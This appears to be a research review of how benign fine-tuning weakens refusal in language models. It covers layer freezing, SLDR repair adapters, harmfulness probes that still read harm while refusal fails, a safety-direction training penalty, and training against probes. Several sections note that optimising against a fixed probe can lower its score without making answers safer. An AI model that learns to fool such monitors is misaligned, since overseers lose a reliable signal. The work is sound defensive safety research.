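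A patching experiment tests one finished set of weights. It shows that the changes training made to Llama's upper layers couldn't stop refusal when the lower layers supplied a clean signal. Other changes to the upper layers could, and training produced them when the lower layers were frozen. Refusal depends on a chain of computation that runs to the end of the model, and a break anywhere in that chain can stop it, even if harmful requests remain recognisable in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result from research on editing facts in language models, which found that the layer where causal tests locate a fact isn't the best layer to edit.

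The same reasoning applies to smaller components. If copying a few heads or neurons from a safe model restores refusal, they are good places to attempt a repair. To learn whether freezing them also protects refusal, a developer would need a new training run on the harmful or ordinary data they expect to encounter. Freezing is less likely to work for PG-PEFT than for Lee and colleagues' method, because freezing a few dozen heads would leave many more ways for training to weaken refusal than freezing half the model. But PG-PEFT would also train only a few components, and a run with little or no harmful data might never weaken refusal in those other ways.

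### Layers that raise refusal and layers that lower it

Some researchers repair the model after training. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues) restores safety-critical neurons, while *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) trains a small repair adapter on two layers. *SLDR* chooses those layers by measuring whether each layer raises or lowers refusal, whereas earlier methods measured only how much each layer mattered.

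Their test builds on the scaling experiments in Li and colleagues' work and in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which used similar scores to find fine-tuning examples that might damage safety. For one layer at a time, they multiply the attention and MLP weights by 1 + α and then by 1 − α. Each time, they count refusals on a test of over-refusal. The layer's score is

score = maximum over α of (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α

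with α set to 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose a model refuses 34 questions with a layer strengthened by 10 per cent and 30 with it weakened by 10 per cent, which gives 4/0.1 = 40. If the counts at 20 per cent are 42 and 26, that gives 16/0.2 = 80, so the layer scores 80.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few layers had large positive scores, many had scores close to zero, and others had clearly negative scores, meaning that strengthening them made the model refuse less. A score that ignores the sign would label both extremes safety-critical. Freezing would keep both unchanged, but Tiwari's other option, training some components more strongly than others, could increase or decrease refusal depending on how training changes each component.

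The formula is biased against negative scores. If a layer gets −80 at one strength and −10 at the other, the maximum is −10, so the score reflects the weaker effect. A layer with −80 and +5 would count as one that raises refusal. The test also counts refusals of harmless questions, so a layer with a high score may mainly cause over-refusal. To show that the layer helps the model refuse harmful requests, researchers would need to scale it and test the model on those requests.

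SLDR trains the repair adapter on the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers. When the model is in use, SLDR compares each request's activations at the highest-scoring layer with those of known harmful and harmless requests. It switches the adapter on only if the activations are more like those of the harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with up to 20 per cent harmful data mixed in. SLDR lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 11.5 to 0.1 per cent, while classification accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent. With 10 per cent harmful data, it cut the share to 0.2 per cent or less in three other models, including Mistral-7B, where the share had been 49 per cent.

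Stable accuracy doesn't show that training only two layers protected the task, because the adapter is off for nearly all ordinary requests. An adapter on every layer might have done as well with the same switch. The main measure counts only responses that Llama Guard marks as unsafe. Lee and colleagues found that this count can fall without refusal returning, and it doesn't detect over-refusal. The hardest requests for the switch are probably harmless questions that sound dangerous, the kind SLDR uses to choose its layers.

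## What a harmfulness probe reads after fine-tuning

The switch in *SLDR* works only if a fine-tuned model still separates harmful from harmless requests internally. A model that has started to comply with harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but no longer act on the difference. Its refusal rate would be the same in both cases, but the components worth protecting would differ.

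Gongce Cao and colleagues tested which of the two happens in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, published in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets: three of general or coding instructions, one of school mathematics and one of medical exam questions. They repeated the training with different seeds, and used full fine-tuning as well for two of the models. This produced 138 fine-tuned versions, 120 of them with LoRA.

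In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Of these, 81 were trained on the instruction datasets, and the other three were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on school mathematics.

### One probe at two positions

In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. Cao and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token.

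The probes are logistic regressions, one for each position and layer of the original model, fitted on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. The same probes were then applied, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version, using 288 new requests of each kind. Reusing them shows whether the information about harmfulness is still where it was in the original model, while fitting new probes would have shown only that it was somewhere in the activations.

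The probes were almost perfect to begin with, so AUROC alone could hide a large change. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / typical spread within a group

retention = separation after fine-tuning / separation before

Suppose the averages are 10 apart and the spread is 1, so the separation is 10. If fine-tuning halves the gap to 5 and widens the spread to 1.25, the separation falls to 4 and the retention is 0.4. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is still about 0.998.

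At the last token of the request, the old probes worked about as well as before in all 138 versions. The AUROC was never below 0.9987, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. These versions include one of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests.

At the last token before the answer, the versions that refused less kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 0.87 for the rest. The harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed in place. The probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, but its original threshold missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests in the versions that refused less. At the request's last token, it missed at most 3 per cent. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found a similar pattern after training on harmful examples: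 the ranking largely survived but the threshold did not.

The table shows median retention for the main test and for several checks.

| Probe or test | Request's last token: refuses less | Others | Last token before answer: refuses less | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe fitted to each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original probe, XSTest pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
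| Original probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Control: probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The control probe predicts whether a request is longer than average for its group, which is unrelated to harm. It also lost accuracy just before the answer, so fine-tuning changes that position in general. But its loss was fairly large even in versions that still refused, and it differed much less between the two groups of versions than the harmfulness probe's loss did. General disruption therefore doesn't fully explain the change in the harmfulness reading.

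The near-perfect scores at the request are partly an artefact of the test, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and a probe could score well partly by recognising the source. On requests from collections it hadn't seen, the probe's AUROC on the original models was between 0.83 and 0.96, and the old threshold at the request's last token caught only 27 to 51 per cent of harmful requests. A developer who wanted to use this probe as a monitor would have to recalibrate it. Retention also fell somewhat on these requests, so "intact" is a slight overstatement outside the main test.

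### How closely the reading follows refusal

Across all 138 versions, less separation remained just before the answer when harmful compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). Within single models, the correlation ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. At the request's last token, separation and the rise in harmful compliance were almost unrelated (0.16).

The pattern also held for individual requests. Each request was placed on a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1. Just before the answer, harmful requests that a fine-tuned version still refused had a median of 0.62, and those it complied with had a median of 0.39. The requests it complied with were still at 0.95 at their last token. For example, after instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B listed tools for collecting email addresses, and that request had moved from 0.65 to 0.01. The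 model still refused to explain how to steal personal information, and that request had hardly moved, from 0.97 to 0.99.

The shift came early in the LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusal. Median retention was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, and it ended at 0.45. At step 25, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. This is what one would expect if the internal shift led to the compliance, but Cao and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations and make no causal claim.

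Even without a causal link, the reading could be useful for comparing adapters, since it takes one pass through the model per request and needs no generated answer or judge. But it can't be used to compare different models. Some versions of Gemma retained 0.42 to 0.50 even though their compliance rose by at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3-32B that became clearly less safe retained 0.57 to 0.76. The relation might also change for adapters confined to a few heads, which the study didn't include.

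### A strong signal in the wrong place

In PG-PEFT, a harmfulness probe may give its best scores to components that don't need protection. If a researcher probes every component at the end of the request and freezes those with the best scores, the method may preserve the model's recognition of harm, which survived in all 138 versions anyway, but refusal could still fail at a later step. The usual method probes heads at "the last token", so it matters a great deal whether that means the last token of the request or the last one before the answer.

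The second position is a better place to look for refusal. There, the original models' probes flagged 97 to 99 per cent of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47 to 83 per cent of harmless ones written to sound dangerous. At the request's last token, the probes flagged only 1 to 6 per cent of those harmless requests. Probes at the second position evidently reflect the model's inclination to refuse more than the content of the request.

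Even a probe at the right position doesn't identify which weights to freeze. Cao and colleagues also fitted probes to the outputs of the attention and MLP steps. Just before the answer, the LoRA versions of Llama that refused less kept 0.36 to 0.37 of the separation in the attention outputs and 0.24 to 0.28 in the MLP outputs. The MLP outputs lost more, although LoRA had trained only attention matrices in these versions.

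Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also argue that fine-tuning leaves recognition in place and disrupts the later step that turns it into refusal. They fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 100 ordinary instructions. The share of harmful answers rose from 0 to 59.6 per cent in one Llama model with extra safety training. When they converted each layer's activations into word predictions, the signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose higher.

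The paper's strongest-sounding result is weaker evidence of where the damage arose than it seems. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusal words over compliant ones. After the final layer, a transformer only rescales the residual stream and converts it into word probabilities, so replacing the whole stream at that point would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage had arisen.

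In the more useful repair experiments, training on 10 safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the Llama model's answers with a fixed apology lowered the harmful share from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without any training. These results would be hard to explain if the model had forgotten which requests were harmful. They also set a demanding baseline for selective fine-tuning, because adding a few refusals afterwards doesn't require choosing which components to fine-tune.

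### Perceiving harm and deciding to refuse

If a probe for recognising harm predicts refusal poorly, one alternative is to train a second probe on what the model does. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026), which studied a case where training on reasoning, with no harmful content, made a model less safe.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 10,000 problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, each with a long written chain of thought. The share of harmful answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent for the 3B model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent for the 7B model. But safety didn't deteriorate in this way in two runs on Qwen2.5-14B, and they didn't see the combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning in Gemma, in Ministral or with a different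 mathematics dataset.

The harm-perception probe distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The refusal-decision probe predicts, for harmful requests only, whether the model will refuse. Zhu and colleagues fitted both probes to each model before and after training. The harm-perception probe stayed about 98 per cent accurate, while the refusal-decision probe's accuracy fell at every layer to that of always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the trained model still recognises harm but no longer acts on that recognition.

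The decision probe is weaker evidence than the perception probe. The original 3B model refused 274 of the 300 requests, so guessing "refuse" every time would be about 91 per cent accurate. At the first layer where the probe beat guessing, it did so by less than a percentage point. After training, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the models still refused about three quarters or more of the requests. The paper's introduction mistakenly says that the refusal rate fell to chance.

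The probe may also have been applied too early. After training, the models wrote a chain of thought for 46 per cent (3B) and 60 per cent (7B) of the harmful requests. About 40 per cent of those answers were harmful, compared with 2 per cent (3B) and 4 per cent (7B) of answers without a chain of thought. In two thirds of the harmful answers that had a chain of thought, it mentioned safety or ethics before the model complied. If a model decides whether to comply while reasoning, there may be no decision for a probe to detect at the end of the prompt.

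### Penalising movement along a safety direction

Zhu and colleagues used these findings to build a new training penalty. To choose the layers, they first measured how much training had rearranged each layer's activations on harmful and on harmless prompts:

ratio = change on harmful prompts / change on harmless prompts

A ratio above 1 suggests a change specific to safety. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model. The decision probe served as a check because it had also performed better than chance in these layers before training.

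They next ran the original model on 520 harmful requests, once followed by a fixed refusal and once by the start of a compliant answer. The average difference between the two activations at each layer, scaled to length 1, is that layer's safety direction s. During training, they compare the model with a frozen copy of the original on the same reasoning example:

displacement = (h_trained − h_original)·s

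loss = ordinary training loss + 0.5 × average of displacement² over the chosen layers

If the displacements in two layers are 2 and −1, the average square is 2.5 and the penalty adds half of that, 1.25, to the loss. The penalty is the same whether the movement is towards refusal or away from it. The training loss uses no safety examples, and the adapter still covers every layer. The penalty also counts changes that reach a layer from earlier ones, which freezing that layer's weights would not prevent.

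The first two columns of scores in the table measure safety. HEx-PHI gives the percentage of harmful answers, and SafetyBench is accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions. GPQA covers graduate-level science, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model | HEx-PHI | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B, reasoning training | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
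| 3B, reasoning training with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B, original | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B, reasoning training | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| 7B, reasoning training with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

By these scores, the penalty returned both models to their original level of safety. Its effect on reasoning is less clear, because the training had produced little improvement to preserve. With the penalty, both models scored lower on GPQA than before training, and the 7B model scored higher on both years' AIME tests than it did with ordinary training. Most of these differences are within the noise expected from such small tests.

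The choice of layers seemed to matter. In the 3B model, penalising only layers 20–26 left harmful answers at 18.7 per cent. Movement along the safety direction had almost stopped in those layers but continued in later ones, much as the damage moved when Lee and colleagues froze layers. When Zhu and colleagues widened the range to layers 19–32, harmful answers fell to 10.0 per cent. In the 7B model, however, widening the range from layers 15–19 to layers 15–23 raised harmful answers from 11.3 to 19.3 per cent.

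However, changing the strength of the penalty shifted the rate of harmful answers just as much, with no clear pattern. On the 3B model's final range of layers, penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 gave 7.7, 10.3, 18.0 and 10.0 per cent harmful answers. Each configuration was trained only once, so the differences between ranges of layers may be partly due to chance. The team also used the HEx-PHI requests both to choose the layers and to test the result. A proper test of the selection would penalise the same number of layers elsewhere, or a random direction in the chosen layers, but the study includes neither control.

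The responses also look less reassuring than the scores. For the 3B model with the penalty, the judge counted 270 of 300 responses as refusals. In 181 of these, the model got stuck repeating its reasoning, and 56 of those loops contained some harmful content. Only 89 were short refusals or refusals after coherent reasoning. In the 7B model, the penalty cut the use of written reasoning on harmful requests from 60 to 18 per cent, but when the model did reason, its answers were harmful about as often as before (42 against 39 per cent). The penalty seems to have made the 7B model safer largely by making it use written reasoning, which it had just learned, less often.

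### Putting the probe's score into the training loss

PG-PEFT trains on a combined objective that includes low toxicity. An obvious way to implement this is to add a probe's score to the loss, so that the model learns to produce activations the probe classifies as harmless. But this could improve the score without making the model's answers less harmful.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried two versions on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. The first trains on toxic internet comments and adds a penalty:

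loss = ordinary training loss + λ × probe's estimated probability of toxicity

with the probe fixed and λ set to 1. The aim is to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. In the second version, the model writes five answers to each prompt, and the probe picks the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to favour one answer over another, then uses these pairs. Here the probe only chooses training examples, and its score never enters the loss.

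The table compares both with versions that didn't use a probe for training. "Original probe" is the AUROC of the probes used in training, and "new probe" is the AUROC of probes fitted afterwards. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and lower perplexity is better.

| Training | Toxic answers | Original probe | New probe | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 | 34.2 |
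| Toxic comments, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 | 33.9 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 | 34.0 |
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 | 37.2 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 | 37.0 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 | 36.9 |

Before fine-tuning, 22 or 23 per cent of the model's answers were toxic. Adding the probe's score to the loss barely helped, reducing toxic answers from 38 to 35 per cent, a difference of three answers out of 100. Using the probe to choose preferred answers worked much better. Using the text classifier to choose them worked slightly better still, but the same classifier also scored the final answers, which gave that version an advantage. General language ability was about the same whichever judge chose the preferred answers.

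New probes detected toxicity less well in models trained with the text classifier than in models trained with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. They warn that the results are noisy and come from a single seed, so the difference may not replicate.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares fixed and retrained probes more clearly. It used probes to teach safe behaviour to models that did not refuse harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the models stayed useful but their answers remained largely harmful. When the probe was updated as the model changed, or a new one was fitted at every step, the models complied with substantially fewer harmful requests but became modestly less useful.

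*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) gives figures for what seems to be the same experiment. At each training step, the model answers harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe at one layer scores every token of the answers. The loss combines this score with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for single linear probes on Mistral-7B and on a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed.

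| Probe during training | Harmful answers | MMLU: Mistral | Llama | New probe's AUROC: Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | Common | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fixed | Still common | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated after each step | Far fewer | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A probe fitted from scratch at each step gave results similar to those of an updated probe. A fixed probe can stop tracking the behaviour it was meant to measure, so a good score on it is not evidence that training has worked. The accuracy of a new probe is not evidence either, because it was the same whether or not the answers had improved. A high AUROC after training shows that a monitor could still recognise harmful content. Researchers have to read or score the model's answers to find out whether it has become safer.

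Even with updated probes, at most 1 per cent of the models' responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked about making a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many responses, particularly Mistral's, were disrupted text. The probe can penalise harmful content but, unlike a dataset of refusals, it provides no examples of good answers.

The same method worked better for honesty. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with a set of them per layer. The model's answers stayed coherent, and it kept its performance on other tasks.

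In these experiments the LoRA adapter covered every layer, and the probe determined only the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* therefore shows that a probe can supply a useful training signal if it stays accurate as the model changes, but not that it can be used to choose which components to train.
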